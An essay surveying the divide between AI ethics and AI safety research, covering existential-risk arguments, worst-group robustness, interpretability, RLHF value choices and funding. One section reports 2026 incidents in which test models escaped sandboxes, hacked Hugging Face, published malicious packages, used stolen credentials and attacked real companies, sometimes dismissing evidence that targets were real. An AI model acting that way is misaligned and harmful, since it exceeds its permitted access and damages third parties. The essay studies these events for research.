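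| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 |

If reasonable people can disagree across this entire range, the calculation does not show which problem is larger, because its result depends on the probability they disagree about.

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid making some such judgement. A government that spends nothing on a risk is treating it as small enough to ignore, whether or not it has written down a figure. Governments also prepare for all-out nuclear war, although there are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. Müller and Spielkamp accept part of this argument. They take long-term risks seriously and are willing to borrow forecasting methods, but they do not want to rank concerns by the numbers.

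They also think that headcount is the wrong measure. On a rights-based view, a benefit to some people cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone else's basic rights, so a wrong done to 10,000 people is just as serious even if many more people benefit. They see expected-value reasoning as utilitarianism presented as neutral arithmetic, since dignity and justice are harder to quantify than deaths. This is a good reason to stop a government from tolerating false accusations in order to fund safety research, but a weaker reason to neglect catastrophe. A company that exposes billions of people to a risk of death without their consent is arguably violating their rights too, and the people who are already worst off would die along with everyone else.

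Their last objection is that extinction would leave nobody to hold anyone responsible, whereas a false accusation leaves an agency to sue, a vendor to question and a victim who can testify. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss because it costs them nothing in the near term, since their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. But this applies only when companies do no more than talk about the risk. A law requiring them to prove a model safe before releasing it would cost them money straight away.

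Müller and Spielkamp conclude that real dialogue is impossible while longtermist frameworks dominate, because those frameworks will always rank extinction above present harms. That follows if the future is worth almost infinitely much. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, similarly compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite harm. A safety researcher who counts only people alive today does not have to rank extinction first. If she came to believe that the yearly chance of extinction was one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight people a year, and she would have to agree that false accusations were the larger problem.

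### Does a system have to work before it is dangerous?

Raji and colleagues object less to the arithmetic than to its assumptions about AI. They argue that many deployed systems do not work. New York's transit authority, for example, went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Worrying that a powerful system will pursue a badly chosen goal assumes that the industry can build systems that reliably pursue any goal. In 2022 they therefore called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature".

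Raji and colleagues make the same criticism of their own field. Fairness researchers often look for the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy as though the system were already accurate. Auditors of hiring tools check whether different groups pass at similar rates but rarely mention whether the tool can identify good employees. Raji and colleagues think that whether a product works is often the more powerful question. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harm and should not be on the market.

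This is a strong argument against buying many of the systems in their database. As an argument against AI safety, it leaves out the difference between ability and reliability. A model may be very good at breaking into computer networks but very bad at staying within the one its operators chose, and the combination makes it dangerous. Some of the literature on advanced AI now also covers ordinary product failure. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a section on products that do not do what people expect, with a taxonomy of such failures.

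Richards and colleagues, who are mostly computer scientists and include a Google vice president, argue that people have time to wait for better evidence. They accept that AI could kill many people, perhaps millions, but think that flawed and rather unintelligent systems are more likely to do so than a superintelligence. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until the whole economy ran without them. Each major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

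In reply, Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could get past most of these checkpoints by manipulating people, hacking into infrastructure and copying itself to other machines. They derive these abilities from the definition of superintelligence, however, and someone who doubts that such a thing is possible will not be moved. Their case about the earlier checkpoints is better. To stop before building a dangerous system, developers would have to recognise it in advance and then agree to stop, and not one laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in 2023. (Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at that institute.)

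Swoboda and colleagues also discuss a proposal that might have appealed to both fields. Some critics hold that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as greed, carelessness and gullibility, so measures against those failings would protect people from both present and future harms. Swoboda and colleagues agree that such measures would prevent many serious harms, but doubt that they make research on extreme scenarios unnecessary, since people might need that research to find out which failings matter most.

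### Can present harms add up to an existential risk?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to connect the two fields' theories of harm by questioning what an existential catastrophe would look like. The usual picture is *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She adds *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulative risk doesn't require any single AI system to be superintelligent or even especially powerful.

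Her example is set in 2040 and uses harms that ethics researchers already study. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible. Attackers use insecure household devices to target power grids, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate a response. Riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars, though a healthier society might have managed each of these problems.

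Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can quickly become global, but not that the damage would be permanent. She also considers whether such complicated chains of events are too unpredictable to be useful, and answers that governments should monitor them, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how anyone would recognise them, and recommends computer simulations to develop the idea further.

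The proposal gives the two fields a research question that neither can answer alone, and people on the ethics side already reason in a similar way. Müller and Spielkamp describe how human rights violations could erode democracy and leave a society too divided to deal with existential threats. They suspect that longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than a rogue AI, although they admit that confirming this would need empirical research.

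The idea of accumulative risk does not settle the older disagreements, however. If surveillance matters because it could contribute to a collapse, its importance depends on how much it contributes. Someone who thinks spying on people is wrong would object even without a risk of collapse, and may dislike seeing the victims' rights treated as a means of keeping society stable. The disagreement about evidence also remains. Researchers can document each harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario separately, but the claim that together they would end civilisation is as much a prediction as the claim that a superintelligence would take over.

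### What happened when failures became real in 2026

If the two fields disagreed only about evidence, their disagreement should have eased in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into real organisations. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called this the first real-world case of the loss of control researchers had long feared, though the immediate consequences were limited.

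On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs. In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines the first three in depth. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

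In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the main public repository for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers restarted it from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July the company had regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

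These incidents weaken some of the earlier arguments. It is hard to call loss of control extremely premature when a model can work for hours on an unauthorised attack and succeed. It is also harder to assume that people will notice the warning signs, since Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. The incidents provide much less evidence for extinction risk. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight, and a model that misbehaves in a badly configured test is far from being able to overpower humanity.

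The incidents also fit the ethics side's account well. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target, a case of mistaken identity much like those in Raji and colleagues' examples. The instructions for all four tests failed to specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Without disputing any of these facts, a safety researcher can ask why the model carried on despite the signs that its target was real, and an ethics researcher can ask who connected it to the internet and who should compensate the victims.

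The public argument was similar. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that OpenAI's agent had cheated to do what it was asked, and had not gone rogue. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, do not dispute the breach but object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned", because investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may overlook management's decisions and end up helping the company defend itself. One would expect this if the two sides had different theories of harm.

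Other critics conceded less. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast in October, Gebru still called the systems "faulty, unreliable" and claims of existential risk overblown. She accused technology executives of using such claims to write their own rules and avoid liability under existing law. Journalists on the left were divided. On 14 September, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) urged readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The same day, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) repeated the distraction argument in *The Intercept*, citing data centres and the military use of AI.

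These few prominent voices suggest that the disagreement has narrowed, though they cannot represent a whole field. Critics can no longer dismiss AI systems that escape their operators' control as purely hypothetical, but they still dispute whether such cases point towards extinction and whether the main fault lies in the model or in the company. The proposed remedies differ accordingly. Anthropic is changing its tests, training and monitoring, and supports a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced models. Nguyen and colleagues want the official investigators, who include the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, to examine what OpenAI's managers decided.

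## Why did robustness, interpretability and value specification not become joint research problems?

Three problems looked like natural common ground for AI ethics and AI safety: robustness, interpretability (understanding why a model produces its outputs) and value specification (stating or teaching what a system should aim for). Researchers can need the same tools for these problems even if they disagree about the risk of human extinction. A model that breaks on unfamiliar inputs or pursues the wrong aim matters both to someone claiming welfare benefits today and to someone worried about far more powerful systems. Yet most researchers in the two fields went on working on these problems separately.

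### What the 2016 agenda left out

The safety field's first engineering agenda seemed to invite collaboration with ethics researchers. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios encouraged needless speculation, and they explained their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Near the end they listed fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems and predicted a "fruitful intersection" with their own. They also proposed training a speech recogniser on standard recordings and testing whether it can estimate how unreliable it is on noisy or accented speech, an experiment a fairness researcher could easily have designed.

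"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused on accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. This definition leaves out harm that the designer foresaw or did not care about. If a company knows that its tenant-screening tool confuses people with similar names and sells it anyway, the harm to tenants is not an accident in this sense.

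*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with real failures. Its newest citation is from 2020, so Raji and Dobbe probably wrote it well before the public quarrel of 2023. One problem is safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. Their main example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on their operators but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A safety researcher might instead treat the crash as a problem of absent supervision and try to design a car that copes better without it.

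Amodei and colleagues had asked how to supervise a system when good feedback is scarce, a problem they called scalable oversight. Raji and Dobbe's example is the cancer adviser that IBM built with its Watson system, in which a Texas hospital invested $62 million. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system relied on medical guidelines and published studies. Then regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised the guidelines for treating that disease. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients before the project ended. Raji and Dobbe add that some tasks may not suit machine learning.

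Raji and Dobbe similarly widen the problem of side effects. The standard example in the 2016 agenda is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. They also count the harm that people do in building a system, such as collecting millions of photos of faces without consent or underpaying the workers who label disturbing images.

The technical problems are still real, since a better pedestrian detector might also have saved the woman in Tempe. But the critique explains why an ethics researcher could read the agenda and find most of her own questions missing. Dobbe (2025) later criticized the International AI Safety Report on similar grounds in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. However, Raji and Dobbe did not revisit robustness, the area where researchers with both aims came to use the same method.

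### Robustness: one method, two literatures

Safety researchers worry about attackers who alter inputs, for example by wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its rules. They also worry about out-of-distribution failure, where a model fails because the world differs from its training data. For example, a cleaning robot might learn on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well and then use them in an office. Ethics researchers more often study models that fail particular groups of people, even when nobody is attacking and nothing has changed since training.

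Suppose a system serves 1,000 people and gives the right answer to 99% of the 900 people in the majority and 60% of the 100 people in a minority. That makes 891 + 60 = 951 correct answers, or 95.1% overall, which hides the minority's lower accuracy. If an engineer finds a change that would raise the majority's accuracy to 100% but lower the minority's to 55%, the total would rise to 955, so anyone who judges the system by its average accuracy will make the change.

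With the same figures, group failure and out-of-distribution failure can overlap. If the company moves the original system to a city where the minority is half the population, overall accuracy falls to 79.5%, although accuracy for each group is unchanged. The only safe guarantee is the accuracy of the worst-served group. If every group gets at least 90% accuracy, no change in the groups' sizes can push overall accuracy below 90%.

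Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this into a training method. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Worst-group training looks for the model *θ* that achieves

min over *θ* of [ max over groups *g* of (average loss of *θ* on group *g*) ]

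The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. Examples from badly served groups then have more influence on the next version of the model.

They tried it on three tasks. In the first, a model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the pictures appeared against water, so the model could learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. In the second, it had to identify whether celebrities were blond, but only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. In the third, it had to determine how two sentences were related, and it could take a shortcut by treating words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction.

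| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training, stopped early: average | Worst-group training, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The large gains came with a drop of one to four points in average accuracy. They also depended on stopping the training early. When Sagawa and colleagues ran the training to the end on the celebrity pictures, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with either method. A large network can memorise its training images, which leaves no loss in any group for the algorithm to reduce. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for fairness researchers, also describes cases where worst-group methods and ordinary training produce indistinguishable results.

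Fairness was part of the motive from the start. Sagawa and colleagues cite the "Gender Shades" audit, and two of them had already presented a version of the idea as a theory of justice in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018). That paper treats accuracy as a resource to be shared out and follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair arrangement does as well as possible by the worst-off group. The researchers also worried that people would stop using a system that served them badly, so that it would collect less data about them and serve them even worse. They asked people to retype tweets in African-American English with an autocomplete tool and used the answers to simulate what would happen over time. With their method, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who stayed rose from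 70% to 85%.

Both papers acknowledge an award from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on advanced AI as part of its programme on global catastrophic risks. The award was probably the $1,337,600 grant for research on AI safety and alignment listed in Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), since Liang co-wrote both papers. A safety funder therefore seems to have paid for a study of how well autocomplete works for speakers of African-American English.

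Meanwhile, the same rule appeared at AIES. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out that a developer can meet the usual demand for equal error rates by making predictions worse for the groups that were doing well. On ProPublica's criminal justice data from Florida, equalising errors gave every group an error rate of 38–39%, while minimising the worst group's error kept all groups at or below about 32.5%. They describe their method as a game in which a "regulator" puts more weight on groups with large errors and a "learner" responds with a new model. The weights grow by much the same formula as in Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. Yet Diana and colleagues, who cite other work on robust optimisation, cite neither of the two earlier papers.

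A shared objective and nearly identical algorithms were therefore not enough to start a joint programme. One reason is that researchers can use the method without answering the other field's questions. Sagawa and colleagues need the groups to be named in advance, based on what is known about misleading cues in the data. An ethics researcher would also ask who chose the categories, whom they leave out and whether anyone should be using the system, but the algorithm runs without the answers. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid naming groups by protecting every group above a certain size. They warn that this makes their method unsuitable for decisions about loans or university admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

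Worst-group training also does little about the failures that safety researchers fear most. It prepares a model for new mixtures of familiar groups, but not for a situation unlike any of them, and it doesn't help if the model competently pursues the wrong goal. It conflicts directly with defending against attackers, because it protects a minority by giving more weight to examples the model gets wrong, whereas classical methods for dealing with bad data throw such examples out. Hashimoto and colleagues admit that inputs from an adversary can easily resemble a minority group. *DORO* (2021) offers a method meant to be fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers, though random outliers are a milder problem than a determined attacker.

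Most importantly, worst-group training was taken up in general machine-learning research, where nobody had to identify with either field. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) points out that such methods often have no explicit fairness aim, yet researchers frequently judge them by the gaps they leave between sensitive groups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023) cites evidence that robust models are fairer and that fair models are more robust. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (November 2026) still reported worst-group accuracy. Worst-group training has therefore lasted without the ethics and safety communities having to talk to each other.

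### Interpretability: who needs the explanation?

Amodei and colleagues summed up transparency as the question of how people can understand what complicated systems are doing, and different people will accept different answers to it.

A bank might score loan applicants by adding 2 points for every £1,000 of yearly income and subtracting 3 points for every missed payment, then lend to anyone with at least 45 points. An applicant who earns £24,000 and has two missed payments gets 48 − 6 = 42 points, so the bank refuses her. A useful explanation would be that she needs either £1,500 more in income or one fewer missed payment. If one of those missed payments is an error, she can ask the bank to correct it and will then get the loan. Researchers call this kind of explanation counterfactual because it describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. For a more complicated model,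 a program can search for such changes by testing altered applications, without looking inside the model.

Ethics researchers study what happens when people get no explanation, or one they can't use. Safety researchers have concentrated more on mechanistic interpretability, which maps a model's internal computations. They use circuit analysis to trace how information passes between parts of a network. They also train sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features that a person may be able to name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most of these mechanistic methods appeared only in the safety literature. Safety researchers want to understand models well enough to monitor and control them, and ideally to notice a dangerous tendency before it affects what a model does.

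Even a complete map of this kind would be of little use to the loan applicant, because it would not tell her which of her circumstances to change or oblige the bank to reconsider. It could help someone acting on her behalf, such as a regulator. The bank may have removed ethnicity from its data, but its model could still infer it from names and postcodes, and a regulator who can look inside the model has a better chance of catching this. Ethics researchers already use autoencoders to study bias in models' internal representations. A map might also show whether the reason the bank gave her was the real one.

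Counterfactual explanations are of limited help to safety researchers. They describe how a decision would change if the input changed, but many different internal computations could produce the same pattern. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, explanations of its test answers may reveal nothing about how it will behave afterwards. Counterfactuals are more useful for finding which features of an input trigger a known failure, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields use them and similar techniques to explain individual decisions.

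The fields have more in common when they ask whether a measurement can be trusted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a safety paper by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. A probe that seems to detect whether the model regards a sentence as true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. On the ethics side, Eriksson and colleagues object that many benchmarks never clearly define what they claim to measure. Both objections are about validity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a joint account of what tests of AI systems can establish may be the largest opportunity to bridge the fields, which would not require anyone to agree on what an explanation is for.

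### Value specification: how to aim, and who chooses the target

In work on values, safety researchers usually ask how to get a system to pursue the goal its developers have in mind. Ethics researchers are more likely to ask who decides the goal. Roytburg and Miller describe this as the difference between treating alignment as a problem of control and treating it as a problem of justice. They consider the two complementary and argue that a truly safe system must also be just, which is true only if safety is defined broadly. A screening tool could follow a landlord's instructions perfectly while he uses it to keep out Black tenants, so a system can be under control and still be unjust. A fair and open vote could also settle on a goal that nobody knows how to train a model to pursue.

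The usual method of training models on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows how a technical solution can conceal a choice about values. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the scores are meant to satisfy

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

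The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. This avoids having to define a goal such as "be helpful", which is harder for people than recognising a helpful answer.

If 70% of raters consistently prefer answer A and 30% consistently prefer answer B, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A chatbot trained hard enough on that score will always answer A, so the minority will never get the answer it wanted. The training has worked correctly, but the developers have applied majority rule, perhaps without noticing that they chose it.

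*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences. It proposes learning a separate reward for each group and then training the model to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. This is the same worst-group rule, applied to preferences instead of errors. For example, if 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, a chatbot that always answers A satisfies the majority every time and the minority never. Giving each answer half the time raises the minority's satisfaction from 0 to 50% but lowers the average from 70% to 50%.

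A celebrity in a photograph is either blond or not, so improving accuracy for blond men reduces accuracy only slightly elsewhere. Preferences are different from errors because groups can want different answers, and someone has to decide whether fairness to the smaller group is worth leaving more people dissatisfied. The rule also gives every group's wishes the same standing, even if one group wants the chatbot to insult another. Roytburg and Miller report a complaint among engineers that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. A formula like this one addresses the complaint, but only after somebody has chosen the groups and decided which preferences deserve weight.

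Written constitutions make some of these choices visible. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and a model then does much of the work of comparing answers that human raters would otherwise do. The company still writes the principles, but people can read them and object to them, which is much harder with a reward model of millions of numbers.

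In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried giving part of that task to the public. They had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, trained a model on the result, and presented the work at FAccT in 2024. The project used a safety technique for an ethical purpose, and the technique's developers published at an ethics conference. But the organisers still decided whom to ask and how to turn the votes into a constitution, and a sample of Americans cannot represent users elsewhere.

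Other researchers doubt that one set of principles should govern every answer. They work on pluralistic alignment, which seeks ways for a model to serve people with conflicting values, for example by adapting to each person or presenting several reasonable views. In October 2025, Adams and colleagues published one such method at AIES, for steering a model towards different values with only a few examples. Adapting to each person avoids forcing a compromise where people can each have their own answer, such as on the tone of a letter. It cannot settle what a model should do when one person's request would harm another, so somebody must still set limits that apply to everyone.

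### Where the fields came closest

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results by topic show which of these problems attract people who take the other field seriously. One of them read each paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper to up to three topics. They then compared the 59 critical bridging papers with the majority, which did not engage with the other field.

| Approach | Share of critical bridging papers | Share of disengaged papers |
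|---|---|---|
| Normative and moral reasoning | 30.51% | 9.87% |
| Reward modelling and learning | 25.42% | 10.14% |
| Transparency, explainability and interpretability | 3.39% | 18.62% |
| Robustness and adversarial resilience | 0% | 20.19% |

None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness, though about 12 would have if the topic had been as common there as in the disengaged papers. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. Only two of the 59 covered transparency or interpretability, but the difference from the disengaged papers is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

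The fields can overlap on robustness despite the zero, because using techniques from both is not enough for a paper to count as critical bridging. Under Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method, a paper like Sagawa and colleagues' would probably count as disengaged. Some of the contrast in the table also comes from the definition, since it is easier to discuss another field's philosophy in a paper about moral reasoning than in one about training algorithms.

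Of the three problems, value specification came closest to uniting AI ethics and AI safety. Papers that bridge the two fields often apply a safety method, such as reward modelling, to the question of whose values a system should follow. But the fields also clash most directly here. Of the 32 papers that reject the other field's framing, 12 deal with reward modelling and 10 with moral reasoning, and some of them argue that contested values cannot be combined into a single target.

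Authors who cross over also don't always apply their own field's methods. Almost half of the bridging papers discuss discrimination and related harms, compared with 35% of the disengaged papers. But at most a quarter of the bridging papers work on techniques for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of the disengaged papers. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the broader pattern, in which people discuss values and governance across the two fields and leave the engineering to specialists.

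Shared terms hid differences between the two fields' tasks, more in some cases than in others. The difference is largest in interpretability, where a perfect explanation for a loan applicant could be nearly useless to someone monitoring a model for deception. In robustness, part of the task was the same, and researchers solved it separately in each field. This suggests that a method useful to both fields doesn't necessarily lead to joint work, because people can use the method without collaborating. Value specification gives the two fields more reason to talk, because it requires both an agreed goal and a reliable way to train a model to pursue it.

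## Did separate funding and careers keep the fields apart?

Researchers who share a problem have little reason to work on it together if they have different funders and are hired for different achievements. AI safety depends heavily on AI companies and on a few donors who made their fortunes in technology. AI ethics depends more on universities and on long-established foundations that also support civil rights, labour and democracy. These arrangements discourage joint work, but the fields split before most of the money arrived.

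### Who pays for each field

AI safety's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts its grants to the field by 2023 at $330 million. It has since sped up its grantmaking, as its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes. Its largest safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

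The other donors give much less than Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, lists eleven funders that together gave roughly $550 million in 2025. Many of the figures are estimates, but they put Coefficient Giving's share at nearly three-quarters. The next largest are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

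On the ethics side, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced more than $200 million in November 2023 to reduce AI's harms and promote the public interest. Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* says the foundations "are collectively contributing" the money, but Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says they "have" invested $200 million, so some of it was probably not new. In October 2025, six of the ten joined four other foundations in a coalition called Humanity AI, announced in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

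| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security and training) | 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving (same programmes) | 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving (same programmes) | 2026, expected | over $1 billion |
| Ten foundations | announced November 2023 | over $200 million |
| Humanity AI | five years from October 2025 | $500 million |

Leclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, calls Humanity AI's $500 million about four times Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on safety. This compares a five-year total with a single year, and it uses an estimate of Open Philanthropy's spending that is well below the donor's own figures. Humanity AI's total averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed in 2025. The coalition has started slowly. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces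 More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, its pooled fund first gave $8 million to 12 organisations, including $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Its members make other grants directly.

These totals overstate the difference between the fields, because universities pay many ethics researchers out of their ordinary budgets. A law professor who studies algorithmic discrimination may never appear in a foundation's accounts.

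Philanthropists still appear to fund more AI safety work than governments do, unless one counts governments' announced budgets in full and leaves out many of Coefficient Giving's grants. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025 together, and another $352 million in August 2026 alone. Government programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union total about $340 million, much of it spread over several years. Some observers believe governments took the lead around 2023, which is plausible for that one year. Britain announced £100 million for its AI taskforce, while Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, although the British figure was a budget to be spent over more than a year.

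Company spending is harder to measure, because companies employ many safety researchers directly and rarely publish what this costs. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds work of interest to both fields. The funder bulletin forecasts that the foundation will spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026. In *Committing to communities* (2026), the foundation also promises $50 million to nonprofits that use AI to serve their communities. These programmes are separate, so sharing a funder need not bring the recipients together.

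### What a joint project would have to give up

Leclerc imagines a researcher who wants to use mechanistic interpretability to study how language models encode racial bias. In this scenario, neither side would fund the work, because safety funders would see it as a justice project and ethics funders would not understand the method. Judging by the funders' own documents, though, each side might pay for half of the project.

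Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and staff invited the most promising to submit a fuller plan. The staff acknowledged that their list was biased towards areas their evaluators knew. They also said they might ask applicants to connect their work to the funder's main concern, AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

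Leclerc's researcher could have met these conditions. One favoured area was the practical use of techniques for looking inside a model. She could have presented racial bias as a test case, because a tool that misses a known bias will probably miss a hidden goal too. The argument is sensible, but it makes the people the model harms a means of testing the tool. She would have had little reason to budget for interviews with them, or to ask whether a bank should use the model at all.

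The researcher could easily justify her subject to the ethics funders. Humanity AI's priorities include holding companies to high standards when they automate decisions about credit. The foundations behind the 2023 pledge listed interpretability among their aims, but the work they described under that heading mostly involved holding companies accountable for bias and campaigning for transparency. The researcher would need to explain what regulators or communities could do with her findings. She would find it harder to justify months of expensive computing on a method that might not work.

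The way funders make decisions adds to the problem. According to the funder bulletin, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member investigating it. It agreed to give $10 million towards the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation. Such speed makes sense for a donor that thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, but it favours work that the staff can judge alone. A project that is half sociology would probably need an outside reviewer.

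Leclerc infers the barrier from the wording of the calls. Rejected applications would be better evidence, but funders seldom publish them. At least one award also appears to be an exception, the Open Philanthropy grant that seems to have paid for a study of autocomplete for speakers of African-American English. That grant supported a Stanford professor's research on AI safety in general, which may have given the researchers more freedom to study fairness than a grant for a narrowly defined project would have.

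Funders can also ask for two kinds of expertise in their calls for proposals. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* (2025) offered up to $800,000 for projects ideally led by one expert in the humanities and another in AI, with research questions from both domains. If a funder did the same for AI ethics and AI safety, applicants would have a reason to keep the half of the project they would otherwise drop.

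### Two ways to make a career

People can enter AI safety without a doctorate. The best-known route is MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) reports that the programme takes about 100 people a year and admits 4–7% of applicants, and that over 80% of its alumni have gone into full-time work on AI safety and security. Participants often go on to work at a nonprofit or an AI company. They can publish a preprint or post their results on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers read and criticise each other's work.

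AI ethics has a more conventional academic career path. Doctoral students write peer-reviewed papers for FAccT, AIES or a journal, then apply for university posts. Others join advocacy groups such as AI Now, whose staff write mainly for policymakers and the public. These groups value a report that changes a law, but such a report may do little to help its author get a university job.

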